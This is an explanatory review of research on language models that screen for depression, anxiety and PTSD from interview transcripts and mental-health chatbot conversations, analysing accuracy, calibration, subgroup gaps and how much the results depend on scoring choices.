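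GPT-4o Mini's answers could still contain some information about who is anxious, even though its accuracy for anxiety was 0.49, slightly worse than a coin toss. For example, a model that flagged 84% of the people with an anxiety disorder and 64% of the others would have an MCC of 0.19, but it would be right about only 49% of people because it raised so many false alarms.

Every model therefore does better than chance. They also do better than always giving the more common answer when judging whether a person has any disorder at all. For PTSD, GPT-4.1 Mini clearly beats that baseline too, but no model does for anxiety, and the result for depression is too close to call.

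A comparison with the PHQ-9 helps show whether a clinic would learn anything new from the models. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* gives the PHQ-9 a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85. At those rates, it would flag 69 of the 81 depressed people in this sample and 71 of the other 474. Its accuracy would be 85%, no better than always answering "no", but it would find three times as many depressed people as GPT-4.1 Mini did.

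GPT-4.1 Mini could still be useful alongside the questionnaire if its 23 correct flags included many of the 12 people the questionnaire missed. The benchmark compares the models only with the SCID and with one another, so it doesn't test whether they add anything to the questionnaire.

### What a better prompt might change

These results probably understate what language models can extract from such interviews, because they come from one short prompt per disorder and mostly small models. Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) varied both the prompt and the model in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*. Eleven models estimated PTSD severity from 1,437 people's recorded answers to open-ended questions. The same people had also filled in a PTSD checklist.

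The full-size GPT-5 did best among the models compared directly, with a zero-shot correlation of 0.44 with the checklist. More reasoning also helped somewhat. The correlation for OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 0.39 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.42 at its highest, and its average error fell from 9.6 points to 8.2.

Background information about the task mostly improved calibration. When Kaliosis and colleagues told a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model how scores were distributed in the sample, its average error fell from 11.0 points to 7.8, but its correlation with the checklist rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. The Kent State models had no such information, which may partly explain why one flagged almost nobody for PTSD and another flagged almost everyone. Telling a model roughly how common PTSD is might fix that, but it would not do much to help the model tell people with PTSD from people without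 it.

The comparison is imperfect because the checklist is a self-report. But even the better configurations in that study stayed below 0.5, so better prompting seems unlikely to make a modest signal strong.

Some kinds of information may also be harder to find in these interviews than others. Zhu, Jin and Coifman had models infer personality from the Kent State interviews, and the models' predictions correlated at most 0.27 with any item on a ten-item personality questionnaire. The models were inaccurate even though they gave very similar answers across repeated runs.

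### Symptoms mentioned in the missed cases

The prompt asked for a short explanation before each answer, so the researchers could look for patterns in what GPT-4.1 Mini wrote about the cases it missed. They used keyword lists to count references to symptoms, impaired functioning and "protective context" (coping, social support and preserved functioning) in each explanation. They then compared the explanations for people the model had correctly flagged with those for people it had missed. The table gives the average number of keyword matches per explanation.

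| Disorder | Symptoms: caught | Symptoms: missed | Impairment: caught | Impairment: missed | Protective: caught | Protective: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 3.52 | 4.20 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Depression | 3.35 | 3.69 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| PTSD | 4.67 | 6.34 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations for the anxiety and PTSD cases it missed contained more symptom words than its explanations for the cases it identified. Missed anxiety cases also had significantly more protective context. For depression, the only significant difference was that explanations for missed cases mentioned impairment less often. The researchers conclude that the errors often arose because the model noticed symptoms but gave them too little weight when the person also seemed to be coping.

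This is plausible, but the symptom counts have another possible explanation. In an example the researchers give, GPT-4.1 Mini answered "no" for depression and explained that there were no clear reports of low mood, loss of pleasure or hopelessness. A keyword search that ignores negation would count all three as evidence of symptoms. If explanations for "no" often list unreported symptoms, missed cases will have high symptom counts even if the participants mentioned none.

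The regression results fit this account quite well. The more symptom words an explanation contained, the less likely GPT-4.1 Mini was to answer "yes" for anxiety, depression or PTSD, and the relation was strongest for PTSD. One would expect the opposite if the model were weighing real symptoms. The symptom counts were also almost unrelated to the SCID diagnoses of these three disorders, with standardized coefficients between −0.02 and 0.05.

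Protective context, such as coping, made GPT-4.1 Mini less likely to answer "yes" for every disorder, with coefficients of −0.53 for anxiety, −0.78 for depression and −0.35 for PTSD. People whose explanations mentioned it were also less likely to have a SCID diagnosis (−0.45, −0.48 and −0.18, respectively). So the model was right to treat coping as a sign of better health, though it seems to have given it too much weight for depression and PTSD. The DSM criteria require that symptoms cause significant distress or impairment, so a clinician would also consider how well someone was functioning.

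A clinician could then ask a follow-up question, but a model reading a finished transcript cannot. The interview script also made coping more prominent than it would be in a conversation about symptoms. One set of questions asked people how they had coped, and the other asked about a time when they felt accepted or supported. Someone with PTSD who answers these questions fully will describe hobbies, friends or a supportive spouse, whether or not they also have nightmares.

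The Kent State researchers caution that GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answers. Their analysis therefore doesn't establish that remarks about coping caused the missed diagnoses. A direct test would be to delete the answers about coping from the transcripts and check whether the model's diagnoses changed.

### Accuracy by sex, age and race

The researchers also reported each model's accuracy for different groups of participants. These are the figures for GPT-4.1 Mini.

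| Group | Anxiety | Depression | PTSD | Any disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Aged 18–44 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Aged 45–64 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Non-White | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

All five models were more accurate for men than for women on depression, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The models may interpret men's accounts of depression better, but the gap could also come from the base rate. In the general population, depression is roughly twice as common among women as among men, and a model that misses most cases makes more errors in a group where depression is more common.

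The subgroup tables list accuracies without the number of men and women who had each disorder, so the size of this effect is uncertain. If 10% of the men and 19% of the women were depressed (about 81 people in total), and GPT-4.1 Mini had the same sensitivity and specificity for both sexes, it would classify 90% of the men and 83% of the women correctly. The actual figures were 91% and 82%, so the difference in base rates alone could explain most of the gap.

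LLaMA 3's gap between men and women for depression is harder to explain by base rates. It was right about 89% of men and 72% of women, and the base rates assumed here could account for at most nine points of that difference. It may have raised more false alarms for women. For PTSD, it was more accurate for women (71%) than for men (59%).

Men and women may also have come from different studies within the pool. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used an earlier sample from the same laboratory, in which 96 of the 102 people were men. If the pool includes groups like that one, comparing men with women partly means comparing people with different jobs and histories of trauma. Several of the benchmark's example interviews are with firefighters.

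The researchers found no consistent pattern by age across the four questions, but on PTSD every model was 14 to 20 points less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for younger adults. Since five different models showed the same drop, the makeup of the age group is a likely cause. If GPT-4.1 Mini missed four out of five PTSD cases at every age, its accuracies would imply that about 17% of the younger adults and 35% of the middle-aged ones had PTSD. The oldest group is too small to say much about, as fewer than 75 people in the sample were over 60.

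Differences by race were mostly small. Accuracy was lower for non-White participants in 13 of the 20 comparisons, higher in three and equal in four. DeepSeek had the widest gap, with an accuracy for anxiety of 0.63 for White and 0.48 for non-White participants, while GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was the same for both groups on anxiety and PTSD. These gaps are less worrying than those in the Facebook study, in which models trained on White participants' posts largely failed for Black participants. But only about 120 people were non-White, so each accuracy figure for that group has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points. The category also combines everyone who was not White, so it could hide poor accuracy for Black participants in particular.

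## One set of interviews, 880 ways of scoring it

The Kent State researchers used a single prompt per disorder, so their study can't show how much the models' answers depended on the prompt. In October 2026 Lin tested this by scoring the same interviews in 880 ways. Lin pre-registered the study by filing the predictions and the analysis code before comparing any score with the labels.

The interviews were all 189 in the DAIC-WOZ dataset. Fifty-seven participants (30.2%) scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, which counts as a positive screen for depression.

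### Eleven models and the choices around them

Each configuration, as this section will call the 880 ways of scoring, combines five choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 11 open models with 1.2 to 21 billion parameters |
| Wording | Fill in the PHQ-8 for the participant; rate as an experienced psychiatrist; rate only symptoms the participant explicitly reports; answer as the participant would; use every cue, including tone and what the participant avoids |
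| Text | The participant's speech only, or the whole conversation |
| Score | Eight symptoms rated with digits, with letters, or with the letters reversed, then added up; or a single total from 0 to 24 |
| Reading the answer | The most probable option, or the average of all options weighted by their probability |

The number of configurations is 11 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 880.

The last choice exists because Lin's software read the probability that a model gave to each possible answer, instead of having the model write a reply. Suppose a model gives "not at all" (0 points) a probability of 0.5, "several days" (1) 0.2, "more than half the days" (2) 0.2 and "nearly every day" (3) 0.1. The most probable answer scores 0, while the weighted average is 0.9. If the probabilities were the same for all eight symptoms, the total would be 0 by the first method and 7.2 by the second.

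### How well the configurations ranked people

The AUC ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75. An AUC of 0.34 is worse than chance, since the person with the positive screen gets the lower score in about two out of three pairs. Lin treats 0.70 as the minimum acceptable accuracy, and 39% of configurations fell below it.

Larger models ranked people better. The median AUC was 0.59 for the smallest version of Qwen2.5 and 0.85 for the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters. The median was 0.59 when models used only the interviewer's speech, so most of what they detected came from the participants' own words.

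Lin then applied the same procedure once to 86 new interviews, the ones in E-DAIC with an automatic interviewer, using transcripts from speech recognition software. The AUC ranged from 0.34 to 0.91, with a median of 0.78.

### Two models with nearly the same AUC

Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 but would flag very different numbers of people. The table shows how the configuration with the median AUC for each model would classify 100 people like the participants, 30 of whom screen positive on the PHQ-8.

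| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 80 | 0 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 29 | 0 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 | 0 |
| Missed | 14 | 1 | 30 |
| Correctly cleared | 62 | 19 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 48% | 70% |

Only Qwen2.5 7B is more accurate than flagging nobody. Mistral 7B finds 13 more people but also gives 43 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed case is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

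This is an extreme example, because Lin picked the pair of models that differed most. Among configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, two whose AUCs were within 0.02 of each other typically differed by 28 percentage points in the share of participants they flagged, compared with 56 for this pair. Qwen2.5 7B's 80 configurations flagged anywhere from 17% to 98% of participants, so this example doesn't show that the model generally flags few people.

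The share of people flagged depended mostly on a configuration's offset, the average number of points by which its scores exceeded PHQ-8 scores. In the middle of the range, each extra point of offset flagged about 13 more people per 100. Some relation is inevitable, as Lin notes, because the offset and the share flagged come from the same scores. But the AUC ignores the offset, so a paper that reports only the AUC leaves out most of what determines who gets a referral.

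### Splitting the variance

Lin used generalizability analysis, a method from psychological testing, to work out how much of the variation in scores came from the participants and how much from the choices made in scoring them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method step by step.

The analyst first decides what the scores should distinguish, here the participants, and which conditions could reasonably have been different, here the model, wording, answer format and text. Every combination of conditions then scores every participant, and the analyst writes each score as a sum:

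score = overall average + participant effect + model effect + participant-by-model effect + similar terms for the other conditions

An invented example with two models and three people shows how this works.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Model B | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Average | 8 | 12 | 16 | 12 |

Ann's average is 4 points below the overall average of 12, and so is model A's. Adding the two effects gives 12 − 4 − 4 = 4, which is exactly the score that model A gave Ann. The same sum works in every cell, so there is no participant-by-model effect. The variance of the people's averages is 16 and that of the models' averages is 32, so the models account for two-thirds of the total and the people for one-third. (With real data, the analyst first subtracts the part of each variance that comes from the interactions.)

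The two models rank Ann, Ben and Cara identically, but with a cut-off of 10, model A flags only Cara and model B flags all three. If model B had instead given Ann 20 and Cara 12, participant and model effects alone would no longer account for the scores. The remaining differences would form a participant-by-model effect, which measures how far models disagree about who is more depressed.

Lin ran this analysis on the 330 configurations that added up eight symptom ratings and used the weighted average.

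| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model by answer format | 15.8% |
| Participant | 10.5% |
| Participant by model | 8.1% |
| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Model by wording | 4.2% |
| Everything else | 17.8% |

Model choice explained almost three times as much variance as stable differences between participants. The standard deviation was about 2.6 points for the models' effects and about 1.6 points for the participants' effects. All the terms that involve the participant together explained 31% of the variance, and the configuration alone explained the other 69%. In the 86 new interviews, model choice explained 26.2% and participants 13.0%.

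These shares depend on which models and people are in the study. A sample ranging from healthy volunteers to inpatients would probably raise the participants' share. Lin tested the effect of model choice by leaving out each developer's models in turn, and the models' share remained 1.9 to 6.3 times the participants'.

Two summary coefficients can be calculated from the table. Dependability is the share of total variance that comes from differences between participants. It applies when the level of a score matters, as with a fixed cut-off, and is 0.11 for a single configuration. The generalizability coefficient leaves out anything that shifts everyone's score equally, so it applies when only the ranking matters. For a single configuration it is 10.5 / 31.4, or about 0.33. Averaging over all the models, wordings and formats raises dependability to 0.53 and the generalizability coefficient to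 0.82, so averaged scores are much more reliable for ranking participants than for comparing them with a fixed cut-off.

### How many people, and which ones

*Predictive multiplicity* is the usual name for conflicting predictions from equally good models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that it poses a serious risk in medicine, where clinics typically deploy one model without considering others that perform as well on average.

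Lin measured disagreement as the chance that two randomly chosen configurations classify a participant differently. Among the 540 configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, that chance was 40%, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Half of the 880 configurations flagged one participant with a PHQ-8 score of 5, and there was no participant on whom all 880 agreed.

Disagreement can arise because two configurations flag different numbers of people or because they flag different people. An identity separates the two. Configurations A and B disagree about everyone whom only A flags and everyone whom only B flags. The difference between the two groups equals the difference between the total shares that A and B flag, so:

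disagreement = |share A flags − share B flags| + 2 × the smaller of (share only A flags, share only B flags)

Suppose A flags 24 people in 100 and B flags 80. If B flags everyone whom A flags, they disagree about 56 people, the minimum possible with those totals. If B leaves out three of A's 24, B must flag 59 people whom A does not, so they disagree about 59 + 3 = 62 people, two more for each person B leaves out.

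About 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement were unavoidable because the configurations flagged different numbers of people. The lenient configurations flagged almost everyone the strict ones flagged, and many more.

That is weak evidence that the configurations agreed about who was most depressed, because configurations that flag 90% of people have little room to differ. Lin therefore had each configuration select the same number of people, equal to the number of positive screens. Configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 still disagreed about 18% of participants (95% confidence interval 15% to 21%). In a clinic with 30 appointments for every 100 people, switching configurations would give about nine of the appointments to someone else, compared with 21 if the lists were drawn at random.

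These comparisons select configurations by their accuracy on the same participants. Lin chose 44 configurations without looking at any labels, using only the two most ordinary wordings, digit answers, symptom sums and weighted averages. Their classifications differed for 31% of participants at the cut-off of 10, and for 21% when each configuration flagged the same number of participants.

### Reversing the answer letters

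Some of the choices that changed the results have clinical meaning. Telling a model to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the typical share flagged by 27 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since GPT-4 also had to guess most symptoms in the essay study.

Reversing the answer letters has no clinical meaning. In one version A stood for "not at all" and D for "nearly every day", and the other reversed the order but kept the same interview, symptoms and instruction. The switch moved the typical share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85 for one model. Even when each configuration flagged the same number of people, the switch changed 21% of decisions, so it also altered how people were ranked.

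One possible reason is that small models favour particular letters or positions. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Phi-3-mini was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off and chose A under all four orderings of the options, although A was right ("heat") in only one. A model that always chose A would rate every symptom as absent in the first version of Lin's prompt and as present nearly every day in the second. Lin did not test this explanation, but digits avoided much of the problem, with a median AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters.

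Even the software mattered. Running Qwen2.5 7B in a compressed form with a different program changed a median of 21% of its decisions.

A clinic could not spot a bad configuration by checking whether its eight symptom ratings were consistent with one another. The median internal consistency (alpha) was high, at 0.91, but a configuration's alpha was unrelated to its AUC. A model can give eight consistent ratings based on one general impression, whether or not that impression is right. Agreement between different wordings predicted the AUC better, but choosing configurations by that agreement worked no better than using the questionnaire's own wording with digit answers.

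### Recalibrating with 40 labelled people

Because most disagreement came from offsets, resetting each configuration's cut-off should remove much of it. Lin drew 40 participants at random, kept the configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 on those 40, and moved each one's cut-off so that it flagged about as many of them as had screened positive. Lin then tested these configurations on the remaining 149 participants. Lin repeated this 200 times and also tried other ways of using the 40 labels.

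| Cut-off | Accuracy | Median sensitivity | Median specificity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, without recalibration | 61% | 83% | 67% | 40% |
| Flags the right number of the 40 | 75% | 56% | 84% | 20% |
| From a linear regression on the 40 scores | 75% | 42% | 91% | 16% |
| Keeps at least 80% of the positive screens | 68% | 78% | 68% | 27% |
| Flagging nobody | 70% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

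Matching the number of positive screens raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved disagreement. The results were nearly the same in the new interviews, where accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%.

Recalibrated configurations were only five points more accurate than flagging nobody (the last row), though they found more than half of the people with a positive screen. Flagging nobody also produces perfect agreement, so low disagreement is not evidence of a good test. The linear regression had the lowest disagreement of the four rules, partly because it missed most of the positive screens.

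The remaining disagreement of about 20% is close to the 18% that Lin found when configurations flagged equal numbers of people. Moving a cut-off doesn't change how a configuration ranks people, so it can't reconcile two configurations that rank them differently.

Pooling helps somewhat. A majority vote of the recalibrated configurations classified about 78% of people correctly. For 71% of participants, at least 80% of the configurations agreed, and the majority was right about 86% of the time. But this group included only 24 of the 45 people with positive screens, compared with 82 of the 104 others, so flagging nobody in it would have been right 77% of the time. The majority still missed 44% of the group's positive screens.

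The models hardly help a clinic that only wants to know how many of its patients would screen positive. An estimate from the 40 questionnaires alone had a confidence interval about 25 percentage points wide, and adding the models' ratings of everyone widened it to about 27 points.

Lin added these recalibration analyses after seeing the results from the new interviews, so they are exploratory. Lin had also pre-registered a prediction that 40 labels would at least halve the range across configurations in the share of people flagged, but the range narrowed only from 100 percentage points to 58.

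### PTSD symptoms and talkative participants

The scores also correlated with things other than depression. Among participants below the PHQ-8 cut-off, those with more PTSD symptoms were more likely to be flagged than others with the same PHQ-8 score. The partial correlation was 0.36 in the original interviews and 0.23 in the new ones, where it was barely significant (p = 0.049). Participants who talked more were also flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted, with partial correlations of 0.25 and 0.26.

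Participants have more chances to mention a symptom in a longer interview, which may explain the second finding, though Lin did not isolate the cause. It is unclear how much the first finding counts against the models, because participants' own depression and PTSD scores correlated at 0.84, so almost any measure of one would also have measured the other.

Averaging more models would not necessarily fix either problem. Kishore simulated models that all gave longer answers higher scores. The analysis counted this shared bias as real variation between people, which made the scores look more reliable.

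### What the title claim means for one model

Lin's title states that language-model ratings of depression "reflect the rater more than the patient". This is true of a score from a configuration picked at random from the 330, but a clinic would choose one configuration and keep using it.

Kishore distinguishes between random and fixed conditions. Models are random if the aim is to generalize to any competent model, and fixed if particular models are the instrument. With one fixed configuration, the model's offset adds the same amount to every patient's score. This shifts the overall level, which a clinic can correct with local labels, but doesn't change the differences between patients. Those differences may still depend on how that particular model scores patients, and another model might rank them differently.

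The title is therefore a fair warning to anyone who compares scores across studies, clinics or software updates, but it doesn't follow that one well-chosen model mostly measures itself, and Lin's own results suggest otherwise. The most accurate configuration in the original interviews used Qwen2.5 14B. With the same cut-off, it classified 79% of people correctly in the 86 new interviews. It caught 24 of the 29 positive screens (83%) and raised 13 false alarms among the other 57 people. Flagging nobody would have classified 66% correctly.

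*Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) reports a similar result from a different method. One language model rated each transcript on 23 questions about symptoms, style of language and distorted thinking. A linear regression fitted to 140 labelled people then turned the ratings into a PHQ-8 score. The average error was 2.91 points on 46 held-out people from DAIC-WOZ and 2.86 on the same 86 new interviews that Lin used. Rewording the prompt raised the errors to 3.22 and 3.31, a change that was noticeable but small compared with the variation in Lin's study. Asking the model directly for a severity score, without the regression, gave errors of 3.51 and 3.87.

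Not every correction carried over to the new interviews. When Lin subtracted each configuration's original offset from its new scores, the typical share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% had screened positive. Cut-offs matched to the original share of positive screens did better, flagging 37%. The two sets of interviews are much more alike than two clinics would be, so a clinic would need to check its calibration on its own patients.

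### Larger models, other interviews and clinicians

The corpus's licence required Lin to process the transcripts locally, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. Lin's models also had to answer without reasoning first. *Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems on the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews, 14 of them with depressed participants. We can calculate how many people each system flagged from the published scores.

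| System | Flagged | Depressed people found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 12 of 14 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 9 of 14 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 11 of 14 | 79% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 | 10 of 14 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 16 | 8 of 14 | 70% |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 0 of 14 | 70% |

These systems flagged between 34% and 51% of participants, while the typical share for Lin's 11 models ranged from 14% to 99%. Better models therefore seem to have more similar offsets, though each system had only one prompt. The better models were not much more accurate, since three of the five only matched the accuracy of flagging nobody, and the gap between 70% and 79% is four people. Configuration also mattered. Lyu and colleagues raised the accuracy of one open model, Gemma 3 12B, from 70% to 85% by having it analyse the interview theme by theme and weighting its judgements by its confidence.

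Studies of other interviews also suggest that larger models give scores closer to the right level. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, severity ratings from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.51 with researchers' ratings. The intraclass correlation, which also drops when scores are consistently too high or too low, was 0.18. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the correlation was 0.80 and the intraclass correlation was 0.74. Lin found that calibration did not improve with size, but the largest model in that study had 21 billion parameters.

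The type of interview probably matters too. Kebe and colleagues used interviews in which a trained assistant asked about every symptom on the rating scale. When the models rated symptoms separately, nearly all those with at least 14 billion parameters had an F1 between 0.85 and 0.88 for detecting moderate or severe depression. The virtual interviewer in DAIC-WOZ does not go through the PHQ-8 symptoms one by one, so models have to infer more and can infer different things. This is a guess, because Kebe and colleagues did not report how often two models disagreed about the same patient.

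The limits of a self-report label affect Lin's AUCs, accuracies and recalibration, which depend on the PHQ-8, but not the variance shares or the disagreement between configurations. When configurations flagged as many people as had screened positive, their classifications differed from the PHQ-8 results for 24% of participants, more than they differed from one another. The configurations may share an error, or the interviews may reveal something that people left out of the questionnaire. Only an independent clinical diagnosis could distinguish these explanations.

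No clinicians rated these transcripts, so Lin could not compare the models' disagreement with disagreement among clinicians. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), 108 mostly early-career clinicians watched simulated psychiatric interviews and marked 100 symptoms as absent, present or impossible to assess. Two clinicians who watched the same video gave the same rating 65.4% of the time.

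The DSM-5 field trials offer a rough comparison for yes-or-no decisions about depression. If two recalibrated configurations each flag 30% of people and make the same decision for 80% of all people, their kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52. The clinicians' kappa for major depression was 0.28. However, each clinician interviewed the patient separately, on a different occasion, while the configurations all scored the same transcript.

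## Estimating depression from conversations with a mental health chatbot

Lin's models used interviews that researchers had arranged with people who also filled in a PHQ-8. A company that runs a mental health chatbot often has only its users' messages. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could estimate PHQ-9 scores from conversations with one such chatbot, Ash. All seven authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, and hold equity in the company.

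Tieleman and colleagues make a reasonable case for estimating depression from chatbot conversations, because questionnaires go missing in a biased way. They cite a study of a mental health app in which more depressed users tended to drop out earlier, and users who weren't improving stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who were. The remaining scores make the average user look better than they are.

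### A week of messages and one number

Slingshot had 4,976 PHQ-9 scores from people who completed the form before their first conversation with Ash. Tieleman and colleagues kept the 3,953 people who exchanged at least 10 messages with it in their first seven days. The median user had 80 messages. For users with more than 300, the researchers sampled 300 at even intervals. They used 3,111 users for training, 420 for validation, and 422 for testing.

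Tieleman and colleagues used Qwen 3.5 27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters. The final layer of a language model normally turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. They replaced that layer with a regression head, a single layer that turns the state after the last word of the transcript into an estimated PHQ-9 total. They then trained the model to minimize the squared difference between estimated and actual totals.

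The transcripts included Ash's replies, and Tieleman and colleagues don't report a version trained only on the users' messages. In the interviews with Ellie, the interviewer's side could give the label away. Including the chatbot's side is easier to justify here, because the same chatbot would produce the replies when Slingshot used the model in practice. But this justification fails if Ash could see the PHQ-9 scores, since it might then steer people with high scores towards talking about their symptoms. Tieleman and colleagues don't say whether it could see them.

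### Training on another model's guesses

Only 125 of the 3,953 users scored below 5, the range for minimal symptoms, because few people with symptoms that mild download a mental health app and fill in a depression form. The model therefore had few low scores to learn from.

Tieleman and colleagues addressed this with pseudo-labelling, treating a model's predictions for unlabelled people as real labels. They first gave conversations from users who had not completed the form to Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger general-purpose model made by Anthropic. The prompt contained scored examples and a warning not to compress estimates towards the middle. From a random sample of 3,000 users, they kept the 521 who had written enough and whose estimated score was below 10.

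The researchers trained Qwen on both the real scores and Claude's estimates, then used the trained model to score 1,892 more users across all levels of severity. They trained a new model on the enlarged set, had it rescore the same users, and trained again. The training set grew from 3,111 users to 5,524. The final system averages the predictions of two models trained in different ways.

The table gives results for the 422 held-out users. The second error column shows the average error across the five PHQ-9 severity bands, with each band weighted equally regardless of how many people are in it.

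| Training | Average error | Average error, bands weighted equally | Correlation | AUC at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scores only | 4.07 | 4.67 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| With Claude's low estimates | 4.26 | 4.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| With repeated relabelling | 3.96 | 4.26 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Real scores only, rare scores given more weight | 4.26 | 4.31 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Average of two models | 3.98 | 4.22 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

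Pseudo-labelling probably improved the model a little, though Claude's estimates alone made the ordinary average error worse. Repeated relabelling helped, reaching 4.26 on the equal-weight measure, but giving rare scores more weight in training did almost as well (4.31) without any new data. That measure depends heavily on the 29 held-out people with minimal symptoms. Moving the estimates for two of them by four points each would change it by about 0.05, as much as the difference between the two methods.

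One reason it did no more may be that keeping only the conversations Claude judged mild adds examples of people who sound well, but none of people who sound distressed and still report few symptoms. Ash seems to have a fair number of such users.

### What an average error of four points is worth

To judge an error of 3.98 points, we need the error of a method that ignores the messages and gives everyone the average score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is the standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.80. The standard deviation here was 6.37, so the error from always guessing the average is

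6.37 × 0.80 ≈ 5.1 points

Using a week of conversation therefore reduces the error by about 1.1 points, or 22%. The reduction may be slightly larger, because the held-out group has a higher proportion of people with minimal symptoms than the full sample, and guessing the average score produces the largest errors for them.

The correlation of 0.67 looks better. It is close to the 0.70 that GPT-4 reached with essays written specifically about depression, and well above the 0.29 to 0.39 that Tieleman and colleagues cite for Facebook posts and text messages. Conversations with Ash are probably about as favorable a setting as everyday text offers, because people open it to talk about their problems, and these users had just answered nine questions about their symptoms, which may have influenced what they brought up.

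Slingshot's stated aim is monitoring, which requires detecting whether a person is getting better or worse. Clinicians generally treat a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful. If the errors in two estimates of the same person were independent, the error in the difference between them would be √2 times the error in a single estimate, or about 5.6 points. The real figure could be lower, because errors that affect both estimates equally, such as those from a person's habit of understating things, would cancel out. Tieleman and colleagues estimated each user's score only once, and they acknowledge that the model still needs to be tested on changes within a person.

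Among the volunteers Hur and colleagues followed, PHQ-9 scores correlated at about 0.8 with scores three weeks later. The Ash users differ a good deal from those volunteers, but a user's intake score might well predict next month's score better than the conversations do. The Ash study has no follow-up scores to check this.

### When four in five people are above the cut-off

Of the 422 held-out users, 339 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Calling everyone depressed would therefore give a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. The model had a precision of 0.91, an F1 of 0.92, a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.64.

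Only one set of counts fits those published figures: 313 correct flags, 30 false alarms, 26 missed cases and 53 people correctly cleared. The model was right about 87% of people. Its whole advantage over calling everyone depressed comes from the 79 people it didn't flag, two-thirds of whom it cleared correctly. That is clearly better than chance, and its MCC is a respectable 0.57, but readers can learn almost nothing about that advantage from the F1 of 0.92. The model gains more at a cut-off of 15, where the sample is more evenly split. It was right about roughly 76% of people there, against 59% for always answering "yes".

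Tieleman and colleagues also report that 88% of estimates fell in the right severity band or one next to it. Placing all 422 people in the "moderately severe" band would be that accurate for 80% of them.

| Severity by PHQ-9 | People | Placed in the right band | Estimated at 10 or more | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 31 | 23 | 3.1 |
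| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 46 | 78 | 3.4 |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 54 | 113 | 3.1 |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 51 | 125 | 5.0 |

(These counts differ by a few people from the ones above, probably because the researchers rounded the estimates before sorting them into bands.)

The model placed only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the right band, and it gave only two of the 422 users an estimate below 5. It also put fewer than half of the people with severe symptoms in the severe band. This happens because a model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average score of people who wrote similar things whenever the text leaves the score uncertain. Its estimates therefore cluster around the middle of the sample, which is about 16 for Ash users.

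### The same model in a general population

Suppose a health service ran the model on 1,000 people, 100 of whom would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. With a sensitivity of 0.92, it would flag 92 of them. With a specificity of 0.64, it would also flag 324 (36%) of the other 900. Of the 416 people flagged, 92 would score 10 or more, a precision of 22%. Among Ash users, the same sensitivity and specificity gave a precision of 91%.

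The 22% estimate is uncertain and probably too high. The specificity was measured on only 83 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.73, and the share of correct flags could be between 18% and 27%. Sensitivity would probably also be lower in a general population. Most of the Ash users above the cut-off scored far above it, and the model flagged nearly all of them. It flagged 78 of the 92 who scored 10 to 14 (85%), and in a general population more of the people above the cut-off would be in that range.

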